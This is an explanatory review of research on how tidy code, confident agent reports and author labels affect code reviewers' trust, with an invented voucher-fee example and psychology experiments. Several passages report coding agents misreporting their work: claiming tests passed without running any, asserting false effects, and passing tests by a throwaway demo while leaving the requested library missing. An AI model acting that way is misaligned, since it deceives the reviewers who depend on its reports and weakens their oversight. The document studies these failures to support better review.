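# How polished code and confident agent reports affect reviewers' confidence

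## What a reviewer sees when an agent submits code

In code review, a second programmer examines a change to a program before it joins the shared version. On a hosting site such as GitHub, this happens through a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes with a written description. The changes stay separate from the main code until someone merges them. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists what the reviewer sees: the description and discussion, the history of edits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes.

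Most of the automated checks are tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the main program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer, which testers call the oracle. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that runs the tests, and usually other checks, each time someone pushes a new version. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of agent-written PRs, counts a CI result as a success only if every check succeeded.

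A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human direction. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which the model calls a tool (to open a file, run a command or run the tests), receives the output and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot all work this way. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) samples from a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five such agents across 116,211 repositories. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents tend to submit cleanly formatted changes with a fluent account of the work, which often ends with something like "all tests pass". The worry is that reviewers take this polish as evidence that the code is right.

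### One small change, from request to approval

Take an invented online shop that waives its €4.90 delivery fee when the customer pays €50 or more. A customer complains of having paid the fee on an order of exactly €50. A developer at the shop writes a one-line request, "Customers who spend €50 should get free delivery", and hands it to a coding agent. The agent searches the project, finds the function that sets the fee, edits it, adds two tests, runs the whole test suite in a temporary environment of its own and opens a PR. (GitHub describes much the same route for Copilot.) The diff of the main file looks like this:

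```
 def delivery_fee(order):
-    if order.payable > 50:
+    # Orders of €50 or more qualify for free delivery.
+    if order.subtotal >= 50:
         return 0
     return 4.90
```

Here `subtotal` is the price of the goods before vouchers and `payable` is the price after them. The fix only required changing `>` to `>=`, but the agent also replaced `payable` with `subtotal`. "Spend" could mean either amount, and the shop meant what the customer pays. Someone who orders €60 of goods with a €15 voucher pays €45 and should be charged for delivery, but the agent's change makes it free.

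One of the new tests covers an order of exactly €50. The other covers the voucher order just described, and its expected fee is zero because it comes from the same misreading as the code. Both tests pass, as do all the older ones, none of which involves a voucher.

The agent then writes its work report, which is its own account of what it did and found. A work report can also appear in a chat reply, but here the agent puts it in the PR description. It states that orders of exactly €50 now qualify for free delivery, that the PR adds tests for the boundary and for vouchers, and that all tests pass. All three statements are true. A colleague opens the PR, sees three changed lines, a clear comment, a green check mark and a confident description, and approves it. This is a false acceptance, meaning a reviewer's approval of incorrect work.

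The PR is also labeled as an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that Claude Code writes the PR description and adds the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot's commits (saved steps of a change) name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and each one links to the session log. That log is a transcript, the full record of an agent's messages, commands and command outputs during a task. Reviewers can open it but aren't required to.

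### What each item can establish

Several of the things the colleague saw are surface cues, which a reviewer can notice without working out what the code does. These are the formatting, the naming, the author label and the summary's confident tone. Other items are more direct evidence of how the code behaves, though each is limited in some way.

| What the reviewer sees | What it can establish | In the delivery change |
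|---|---|---|
| Diff | Exactly which lines changed; correctness only for a reader who works out the behaviour and knows the requirement | Shows `payable` giving way to `subtotal` |
| Formatting and names | That the code follows conventions and is easy to follow | Tidy before and after |
| Code comment | What the code is meant to do | Leaves open which amount counts |
| PR description | What the agent claims to have done | Accurate, but omits the swap |
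| Tests in the PR | That certain inputs give certain outputs, if they pass | The voucher test expects the wrong fee |
| CI result | That a separate system ran the listed checks on this version | All green |
| Author label | Who or what wrote the change, and so whose track record applies | An agent, at a developer's request |
| Transcript | Which commands ran and what came back | Confirms that the tests ran |

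The colleague could have caught the fault in the diff, by noticing the swapped amount and asking what the shop's rule is, or in the voucher test, where the expected value shows the misreading. A reviewer who checks only whether the test passed will not see the misreading.

### A recorded test result and a sentence about one

An agent's statement that "all tests pass" is a different kind of evidence from a green CI mark, though both appear to report the same thing. The model that did the work also wrote the statement, which can be false even when the code is fine, because the agent may have run no tests, run only some of them, or run them before its last edit. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having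 run any.

A claim can also go wrong about effects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which a user reported missing database tables. The agent added set-up code and asserted that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the set-up routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. The edit was real and the claim about it was false. (Such cases are not exotic: 37.24% of the 435 work reports that they sampled contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.)

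GitHub's *Status checks* explains that external systems usually create CI results, and that a check can include build logs and test results for the reviewer to open. An agent cannot produce a CI result just by writing a sentence. But a green mark doesn't guarantee that the tests ran. A job that GitHub skips still reports "Success", and anyone with write permission can set the state of any check in the repository. A project can require that a particular app set the result, and GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* covers the error that appears when another source has set it.

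The CI results may also not exist yet. When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub by default doesn't run the project's CI workflows until a person approves them, because the workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to inspect the change before approving the run. Administrators have been able to waive this step since March 2026, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced. If they haven't waived it, a reviewer can read "all tests pass" when the tests have run only in the agent's own environment.

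The delivery change still gets through even if the CI run is genuine and complete, because CI confirms that the tests ran but doesn't check what they test. As Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the agent derives both the program and its tests from its own interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program and tests can agree with each other while both disagree with the specification. Even when the interpretation is correct, the agent tests only the behaviours it thought of.

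Their experiment is relevant to that last point. They planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the builder's own tests with tests from a second agent that started in a fresh context. The second agent's tests caught more of the faults (p = 0.006 after correction) but included a few wrong expected answers. Using another company's model for the second agent brought no further improvement. Because the builders' original programs were correct, the experiment measured how thorough an agent's tests are, not how often a shared misreading lets wrong code through.

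Agents can also work to pass the tests instead of delivering what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to deliver a software library. When they had access to the tests while working, they passed them by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, and left the requested library unused or missing.

By one measure, agents write better tests than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that 6.4% of the test methods added in agent-supported PRs had no oracle, compared with 10.6% in human-authored PRs. A test without an oracle can pass without comparing anything. This measure doesn't cover tests like the voucher test, which had an oracle that was wrong.

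In Dautovi and Wu's framing, a reviewer needs evidence that addresses the particular change, and a related test file somewhere in the project does not establish that any test exercises the altered lines. This is hard to judge, even when people are looking for it. Dautovi and Wu had two people use a rubric to label 25 PRs for whether the evidence matched the work, and the two agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.154, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

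### How much of this developers look at

Yang and colleagues assume that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so the work report often becomes the main account of what happened. Interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), support this. Few of the developers watched their agents live. They reviewed the work afterwards and had settled on shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful picture of its work, treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and skimmed the change summary. One developer described glancing over the closing summary to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said", which only checks one part of the agent's account against another.

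Another participant, by contrast, read and approved every line because colleagues rely on them to know exactly how the code works, and several were less strict only for prototypes. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers. Their tasks were small, which may be why watching the agent seemed unnecessary.

By contrast, close attention was common in an earlier study, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025). Participants working in the code editor Cursor followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed diffs or explanations after 75% of its responses.

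The products have since moved towards asking users for less approval. Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on several plans would by default send each action to an automated check instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approve 97% of permission prompts anyway, and cites a customer, Nuro, whose agents work overnight and return finished PRs by morning. This evidence comes from a vendor supporting its own feature, and users answer a permission prompt by judging whether a command is safe to run, not whether the code is right. Users who approve fewer actions may also still pay as much attention. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users let more actions through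 automatically but also interrupted more often.

Well-known practitioners publicly disagree about how much of an agent's code to read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses the writing of four of them. One, Steinberger, says he knows his system's architecture and overall design but does not read the code. The study also quotes the opposite rule: "I'm not shipping code I don't understand."

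### When higher confidence is a mistake

Even if tidy code and a fluent report make reviewers more confident, that isn't necessarily a mistake. If careful work tends to look careful, polish is evidence of care, and a reviewer who ignored it would lose useful information. Polish inflates confidence only if confidence rises by more than this evidence warrants.

How much it warrants depends on cue validity: how much more often the cue appears with correct code than with incorrect code. Probability theory gives the exact rule,

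odds of correctness after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | correct) / P(cue | incorrect).

Say that 80% of an agent's changes are correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. Say that 95% of its correct changes come with a polished report, and so do 90% of its incorrect ones. The ratio is about 1.06, and the reviewer's confidence should go from 80% to 81%. A reviewer who goes to 95% has overshot badly. If only 30% of the incorrect changes came so well presented, the same polish would justify about 93%. (These numbers are made up; the point is that identical rises in trust can be right for one agent and wrong for another.)

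An experiment can show that polish raises trust by finding that people rate neat code higher than a messy version of the same code. Whether that trust is inflated depends on how well polish predicts correctness in the work reviewers actually receive, which the experiment doesn't measure. Inflation could also be shown by evidence that reviewers' decisions get worse, for instance that false acceptances rise without a matching rise in correct approvals.

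*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is approving plausible code without enough scrutiny, from under-reliance, which is rejecting useful work despite sufficient evidence. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for the paper say they trust AI-written PRs less to begin with. But a reviewer who starts with little trust can still become too confident because of a good summary.

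Watanabe and colleagues found that projects had merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code PRs from early 2025, and 91.0% of comparable human PRs. But merge rates don't directly measure reviewers' confidence or whether the code worked. As Dautovi and Wu note, a merge also depends on how much attention the reviewer could give, on project policy and on who knows whom.

The reviewer's confidence, the correctness of the reviewer's judgment and the truth of the agent's account can vary independently. In the delivery change, the reviewer was wrong to approve the code even though the agent's account was accurate. If the agent had changed only the `>` and falsely claimed to have run a test, the same approval would have been right.

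## How ease of reading becomes confidence in correctness

The colleague who approved the delivery change needed only a few seconds to read its three tidy lines. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to read or take in, and they have found that it affects what people believe. But fluency causes false acceptances in code review only if the extra confidence leads reviewers to stop checking sooner and ease of reading is a poor guide to whether the code works. There is less evidence on those two points.

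### Easy statements seem truer

The research began with studies of repetition. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe a 1977 experiment in which Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false. In a second session, participants rated twenty of those statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and gave the repeated ones higher truth ratings. According to *Is it all about the feeling?*, researchers have since replicated this more than 50 times.

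Begg and colleagues showed in 1992 that remembering having heard a statement, and counting that in its favour, can't fully explain why people judge familiar statements true. They told participants that every statement in one voice was true and every statement in another was false. Later, the participants were more likely to judge the "false" statements true than statements they had never heard. They had forgotten which voice made each statement, but the statements were still easy to process.

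*Illusory implications* describes a rival account in which people believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. That could explain the effect of repetition without ease of reading, but it does not easily explain an experiment that varied only the colour of the text. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. Participants judged statements in the easy-to-read colours true more often than chance, and those in the harder colours true at chance level.

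*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports a small effect for text colour, d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For repetition it cites d = 0.49, from a meta-analysis of 70 studies. But it also cites a colour experiment with effects between 1.09 and 1.65, so the size of the colour effect is very uncertain. *Processing of veracity cues* notes that there is little research on visual ease. Code formatting is closer to text colour than to repetition, so I expect layout alone to have a modest effect.

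Messy writing can also reduce trust for reasons other than being hard to read. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, had 301 people rate short posts about multiple sclerosis from 0 to 100. Five misspellings lowered a post's rating by 8.86 points, five words in needless capitals lowered it by 6.41, and both together lowered it by 14.33. A reader may take such errors as a sign that the writer knows little or didn't bother to check. A reviewer can make the same inference about a programmer from erratic indentation, apart from how easy the code feels to read. An experiment that only compares neat code with messy code can't separate the effect of this inference from the effect of reading ease.

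In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong, 2022), participants invested less money in a hypothetical company when its chart was blurred, cluttered or otherwise degraded. But neither accuracy in reading the charts (p = 0.096) nor reported effort differed significantly between degraded and undegraded charts. So the charts' appearance affected trust, but ease of reading may not have been the reason.

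### When a reader stops checking

A confident reviewer might still keep checking. The heuristic-systematic model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, includes a rule for when people stop. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code* proposed a version of the model for programmers, partly with computer-generated code in mind, and *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (2017) tested it on programmers.

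Heuristic processing means judging by learned rules of thumb, as when a voter goes by party alone. Systematic processing means examining the content itself, as when a voter compares the candidates' positions. People can do both at once, and they try to become as confident as they need to be with as little effort as possible. The sufficiency threshold is the level of confidence at which they stop and decide, and it rises when they care more about being accurate. Ryan, Walter and colleagues suggest in *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* that a programmer may treat code for an education site differently from code for a nuclear reactor.

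Programmers learn early that good code is readable, organised and properly commented. The 2017 paper treats these conventions as heuristics, and in its experiments programmers gave more readable code higher trust ratings. It draws on an earlier study that grouped the influences on programmers' trust into reputation, transparency and performance. A programmer can judge reputation without opening the code, and can form an impression of transparency, or how understandable the code seems, from a quick look. Judging performance, or whether the code meets the project's needs, takes in-depth checking. Ryan and colleagues also hypothesise that programmers work by elimination and abandon code that looks too hard to follow. If so, polished code would pass that first screening whether or not it worked.

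In the delivery change, the colleague may have had a low threshold because only a €4.90 fee was at stake. If so, the tidy lines and the green check mark were enough to reach it, and the colleague never opened the voucher test. If the model is right, even a small effect of polish can end the review for someone just under the threshold, though it makes no difference to a reviewer far below it.

The model is hard to test, though, because nobody can observe a threshold directly, and a low threshold can explain any case where a reviewer stops early. The 2017 paper used the time programmers spent on each piece of code as a sign of how they were processing it. But readable code also takes less time to read carefully, so a short review isn't necessarily shallow.

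### When ease is good evidence

Relying on ease can be sensible. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) describe ease as a cue that people use to judge things they can't observe directly, such as truth. Unkelbach (2007) argues in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because statements that are easy to process are usually true.

He tested this by teaching people to associate easy reading with falsehood. Participants first judged obviously true or false statements, such as "A day has 24 h." In one condition, every false statement was in an easy-to-read colour and every true one was in a hard-to-read colour. When these participants moved on to obscure statements, they judged the hard-to-read ones true more often than the easy-to-read ones. Silva and colleagues found that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between colour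 and truth, and that a reversal learned from colour didn't carry over to repetition when both varied at once.

So reviewers could probably learn that polish is weaker evidence of correctness in an agent's code. But the participants in Silva and colleagues' experiment saw "correct" or "wrong" after each of sixty training statements, while a reviewer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it until months later, or ever.

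Reber and Unkelbach use probability theory to defend the common habit of treating fluency as a sign of truth. They argue that any fact has one true version and many false ones, so people should meet the true version more often, and that speakers mostly say what they believe. If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among those a person has met. They conclude that people are justified in using fluency to judge truth as long as this share is above one half.

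This is a low bar for code review. When the terms cancel, fluency doesn't help anyone tell true statements from false ones, and any accuracy comes from the base rate of true statements. If most changes were correct, a reviewer who approved every neat change would be right more often than not, but would also approve every faulty change that was neat.

### A worked example

The earlier updating rule, prior odds × P(cue if correct) / P(cue if wrong), shows what happens when a reviewer applies a habit learned from human code to an agent's code. The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer knows that 70% of the changes she receives are correct, so her prior odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. In code by human authors, clean style appears in 80% of correct changes and 40% of wrong ones, so seeing it should double her odds to 4.67, a probability of 0.82.

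An agent's changes are also correct 70% of the time, but clean style appears in 98% of its correct changes and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio is now 1.03, which raises the odds only to 2.41 and the probability to 70.6%. If she keeps using the ratio she learned from human code, she will put the probability at 82.4%, about 12 points too high. With a sufficiency threshold of 80%, she will then stop checking as soon as she sees that the code is clean, when the right ratio would have left her more than nine points short and she would have read on.

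Counting the changes shows what else she loses:

| Out of 1,000 changes | Human authors | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and clean | 560 | 686 |
| Correct and not clean | 140 | 14 |
| Wrong and clean | 120 | 285 |
| Wrong and not clean | 180 | 15 |
| Share of clean changes that are correct | 82% | 71% |

If the reviewer approves clean code on sight, she lets through 120 of the 300 wrong changes in the human code and looks harder at the other 180 because their style is messy. With the agent's code, she lets through 285 of the 300, because only 15 are messy enough to prompt a closer look.

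The reviewer could make a larger error by treating tidy layout, good names and a confident summary as separate pieces of evidence. If she doubled her odds for each of two cues, she would reach 90%. The second doubling is justified only if the second cue still helps distinguish correct code from wrong code once she has seen the first. If an agent produces both cues every time, the second adds almost no information.

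This doesn't mean the reviewer should distrust the agent. If it were right 80% of the time, its clean code would meet her threshold because of that track record, with the polish adding only about half a point.

### Do language models weaken the link?

The example assumes that an agent's wrong code is nearly as clean as its correct code. The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues for something close to this in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, misapplied rules, overconfidence and ambiguous specifications, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often catch these mistakes. A language model generates probable next tokens (fragments of text), so its code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

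This is a good reason to expect polished mistakes, but it doesn't show how common they are. A model that struggles with a task might also write clumsier code, so reviewers could still learn something from style. Training that rewards convincing work could instead lead the model to write polished code even when it struggles. The link between tidy code and correct code may not have been strong before agents either. Many programmers already used formatters, which lay out code automatically whether or not it is correct.

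In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that the polish of AI code, which they call "surface plausibility", makes reviews shallower, so that reviewers catch fewer faults. One practitioner they quote says that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". In their theory, scepticism has the opposite effect because it makes people read more closely. They built this causal theory from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, which they sorted through using language models. They say the theory still needs testing and warn that language models may have written some of the posts.

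The effect of presentation on readers is the best-measured part of the argument, since the experiments above show that it can raise belief and trust. Spinellis and Agarwal and colleagues also make arguments about code, but neither work measures how often clean style appears in correct and in wrong changes, for people or for agents. Measuring this would require establishing which changes were correct, having judges rate their style without knowing which were correct, and comparing the ratio of the two rates for people and for agents.

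In Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub sample, the share of merged agent PRs that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the level for human-written PRs, about 14%, by early 2026. This suggests that projects changed their review habits, though a recorded review can still be shallow. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

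Spinellis also argues that someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand can't make progress without understanding it, whereas a reviewer can approve an agent's change while wrongly believing they understand it. Code that feels easy to read encourages that belief. He connects this with the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand devices such as can openers and sewing machines much better than they do. He doesn't test whether the illusion affects reviewers, but it would explain how someone could read every line and still miss a fault.

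### Hard-to-read text doesn't make people more careful

If ease makes people stop early, difficulty might make them think harder. A well-known experiment seemed to show this. Participants solved more of the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test when the text was in a hard-to-read font. The test has three maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

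The original study had only 40 participants, and its result didn't hold up. The economist Terence Burnham tried to replicate it with 20 people and found no effect, according to the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2016). He then joined Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), whose paper *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts, covering more than 7,000 people, and found no effect on how many problems people solved. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016) gives the averages as 1.43 out of 3 for the easy font and 1.42 for the hard one.

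Meyer and colleagues also looked for the effect in particular groups and settings, including people of different cognitive ability, and didn't find it. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) tested whether weak number skills had been hiding a benefit, and hard-to-read fonts still didn't help.

The finding that easy statements seem truer rests on different experiments, so these failures don't undermine it. But they count against the idea that ease controls how hard people think, which is close to what the threshold account assumes. The account could still hold if a difficult font lowers confidence too little to bring anyone back below the threshold, but then small differences in ease would rarely change how much a reviewer checks.

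Making an agent's code uglier probably won't make reviewers more careful. Meyer and colleagues found that hard-to-read fonts slightly increased response times, so reviewers may spend longer on ugly code without catching more faults.

### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias can also cause these false acceptances. People tend to defer to a machine because it is a machine, and so do less checking themselves. Spinellis distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the automation didn't address. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting `subtotal` because the agent chose it, and an error of omission by not noticing that a needed test is missing because the agent didn't mention it.

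Fluency depends on how the code reads, whereas automation bias depends on who or what the reviewer thinks wrote it. Researchers could separate them by showing reviewers the same faulty code in neat and messy versions, and telling some that a person wrote it and others that an agent did. If reviewers approved the neat version more often under both labels, automation bias couldn't explain the difference. Fluency couldn't explain a higher approval rate for both versions under the agent label.

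Research on ordinary statements suggests that beliefs about the source can matter more than presentation. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source when judging its truth. Adding pictures, which the authors presumed would make the statements easier to process, had no effect. The paper also cites Unkelbach and Greifeneder's finding that advice and repetition each affected judgments and that their effects were additive.

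Beliefs about the source can also lower trust. Rahman and colleagues found wariness among practitioners, which is the opposite of automation bias. Hiding the author label wouldn't stop a wary reviewer from trusting clean style too much, and messier formatting wouldn't help a reviewer who defers to the agent.

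## Experiments on code formatting and readability

The fluency experiments mostly used trivia, which is very different from code. The nearest equivalent with real code is *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness*, in which Gene Alarcon of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues had professional programmers rate Java code that broke the usual conventions to varying degrees. Formatting changed how much the programmers trusted the code, but the study can't show whether formatting led them to make mistakes. Some results were also in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted.

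### Eighteen Java classes

The researchers took 18 Java classes (self-contained units of a Java program) from public repositories and varied their stated source, readability and organization. A heading above each class gave its source as "Reputable" or "Unknown", with no further explanation. Readability and organization could each be high, medium or low. This made 18 combinations (2 × 3 × 3), with one class for each.

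*Developing a Mechanism to Study Code Trustworthiness*, by Walter, Gamble and colleagues, describes how researchers made code less readable and less organized. To make it less readable, they misplaced capitals and the curly brackets that mark off blocks of code, indented lines wrongly, and let lines run too long or left out the blank lines between groups. To make it less organized, they scattered related functions, declared several variables on one line, made the order of execution harder to follow and handled errors badly. A class at the medium level generally had three to seven such violations. One at the low level generally had more than seven, of at least two kinds, and the researchers spread them inconsistently so that the code would look like the work of one careless programmer or of several people.

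Every class still compiled and worked as intended. The researchers also removed all comments, because a programmer might rely on them instead of reading the code.

*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021), a review of 54 studies, uses "readability" for things that help a reader understand a program, such as meaningful names, and "legibility" for spacing, indentation and capitals. By these definitions, the "readability" that Alarcon's team varied was mostly legibility, much of which an automatic formatter can quickly fix.

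Participants saw each class as an image under a short description of its purpose. They rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and chose whether they would use it. Those who would not use it were asked why. The laboratory group had 53 programmers with an average of 13 years' experience, most of them military programmers or contractors. Another 73 did the same task online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

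| | Trust, laboratory (1–7) | Reading time, laboratory (seconds) | Trust, online (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High readability | 4.85 | 171 | 4.98 |
| Medium readability | 4.05 | 190 | 4.78 |
| Low readability | 4.11 | 207 | 4.76 |
| High organization | 4.02 | 191 | 4.59 |
| Medium organization | 4.49 | 169 | 4.93 |
| Low organization | 4.50 | 208 | 5.00 |
| "Reputable" source | 4.59 | 203 | 5.08 |
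| "Unknown" source | 4.08 | 175 | 4.60 |

In the laboratory, the most readable code scored 0.74 points higher than the least readable. Nearly all of that difference came from the first few violations, since medium and low readability didn't differ significantly. The source heading, a single unexplained word, made a difference of 0.51 points, about two thirds as much.

### Two results against prediction

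The researchers expected programmers to spend less time on code from a reputable source, because a good reputation would let them decide early. Instead, the programmers spent 28 seconds longer on it. The researchers attribute this to programmers using the source to decide whether code is worth reading at all. Some participants wrote that they wouldn't take server set-up code from an unknown source, however it looked.

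If that explanation is right, a reassuring cue can lead to more checking, which counts against the idea that reassurance ends a review early. But these programmers were choosing code to reuse and could drop an unpromising class. A reviewer has to deal with a pull request in the queue, so the result may not apply to code review.

The other surprise was that programmers trusted well-organized code less, at 4.02 compared with 4.50 for the least organized code. The paper suggests that disorganized code made people read more closely, and that they came to trust it as they got to know it. The reading times don't fit this explanation very well. Programmers spent the least time on code of medium organization, yet trusted it almost exactly as much as the least organized code. Across the whole laboratory study, longer reading was associated with lower trust (r = −0.26).

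Another possible explanation is the choice of programs. Each combination of factors had only one class, so six particular classes represented high organization and six others represented low organization. If the six well-organized classes happened to do riskier jobs, programmers would have trusted them less whatever their structure. The paper concedes that quirks of individual classes might explain how the three factors interacted, but it defends the overall organization result as an average over all the code. Six classes per level is not many to average over, though. The same concern applies to the readability result, although that result matched the prediction. The p-values (below 0.001 for both) concern whether other programmers would react the same way to these 18 classes, not whether the results would hold for different classes.

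### What the online study replicated

The online participants also trusted readable code and reputable sources more, and well-organized code less. The source effect was nearly unchanged at 0.48 points. The readability effect fell from 0.74 points to 0.22 and was barely significant (p = 0.050). None of the three factors had a significant overall effect on reading time. According to the paper, these participants earned $10 instead of $50 and worked unobserved, so some may have rushed and others may have stepped away mid-task.

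Both groups rated the same 18 classes, so the online study can't rule out that the classes themselves caused the differences. That would also explain why the odd organization result appeared again.

Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues (2020) used a different design in *Effects of Reputation, Organization, and Readability on Trustworthiness Perceptions of Computer Code*. They split 54 online programmers among the 18 combinations, an average of three per combination. Source again affected trust. They also report a trend toward preferring conspicuously well or badly organized code to code in between, especially when readability was low. This differs from the 2017 pattern, so it's hard to say whether organization raises or lowers trust, or affects it at all.

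In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) recorded programmers' eye movements, again varying the code's source, readability and organization. Programmers looked more often and for longer at the altered code, and misused capitals and badly placed declarations drew the most attention. Because clean code also needs less attention, eye movements, like reading times, can't show whether programmers found it easy to read or read it carelessly.

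### Nothing for the programmers to miss

The classes in this study all worked, and none contained a planted bug. If a programmer rated a tidy class 6 and a messy one 4, any mistake was in trusting the messy class too little. The study therefore shows that formatting changes trust, but it can't show whether formatting leads reviewers to accept faulty code.

Walter and colleagues started with the opposite concern, that programmers waste time rewriting sound code because it looks wrong. They hoped that machine-generated code in a familiar style might become as trusted as code written by people. That was reasonable in 2017, but whether that trust is still desirable depends on how often well-styled machine-generated code is wrong.

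The set-up also left out much of what a reviewer has in a pull request. Participants had no comments or tests, and only a general description of what the class was for. They couldn't run the code, though some said they wanted to. Indentation may matter less to a reviewer who has test results.

### Finding planted faults

To learn whether code style affects reviewers' accuracy, researchers have to plant faults in code and count how many the reviewers find. Albayrak and Davenport did this in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010). They gave 88 first-year students at Bilkent University in Ankara a Java program of about 100 lines with six functional faults (faults in what the program does). Each student got one of four versions of the program and a checklist that covered functional faults and style.

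| Version | Students | Functional faults found, of 6 | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 23 | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| 10 naming defects | 22 | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| 10 indentation defects | 19 | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| 6 naming and 4 indentation defects | 24 | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Students whose version had bad indentation found about 25% fewer faults than the others (p = 0.042), while bad naming made no significant difference (p = 0.812). On this evidence, clean layout helps people find faults, contrary to the fear that polish hides them. The benefit is limited, though, as students with the clean version still missed nearly four of the six faults.

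Students who read the version with ten naming defects had as much extra to report as those with messy code, yet they did slightly better on the real faults than those with the clean version. This suggests that the time spent reporting extra problems doesn't explain why students with messy code did worse.

Students reported more false alarms in the version with both kinds of defect than in the clean version, but fewer in either version with a single kind. Both the 2017 trust paper and Walter and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that badly formatted code draws more false alarms, and the trust paper interprets the increase as a sign of distrust. The differences may be due to chance, since the groups had about twenty students each and the standard deviations were close to three. The students also had no experience of inspecting code, and the researchers hadn't assigned them to versions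 entirely at random.

Professional developers seem to benefit from good names. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find one fault in each of several 15-line functions. The names in each function were either full words, abbreviations or single letters. Developers found the fault 19% faster with full words, and abbreviations were no better than single letters.

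The paper uses a login check to show why this might happen. The faulty line, `return username == user and password == user`, compares the password with the stored user name. With single letters it becomes `return u == u1 and p == u1`, and nothing looks odd. Similarly, in the delivery change, the names `payable` and `subtotal` gave the colleague a chance to wonder why one had replaced the other. If the variables had been `a` and `b`, the diff would have shown one letter replacing another, and only someone who looked up both would have known that it mattered.

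*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* reports a similar result for 88 Java developers, who found a fault about 14% faster when names were longer and more descriptive. With these names, they also spent more time on the lines before the fault and jumped back and forth less. They seem to have been following the program's logic, which is slight evidence against the idea that easy-to-read code encourages skimming.

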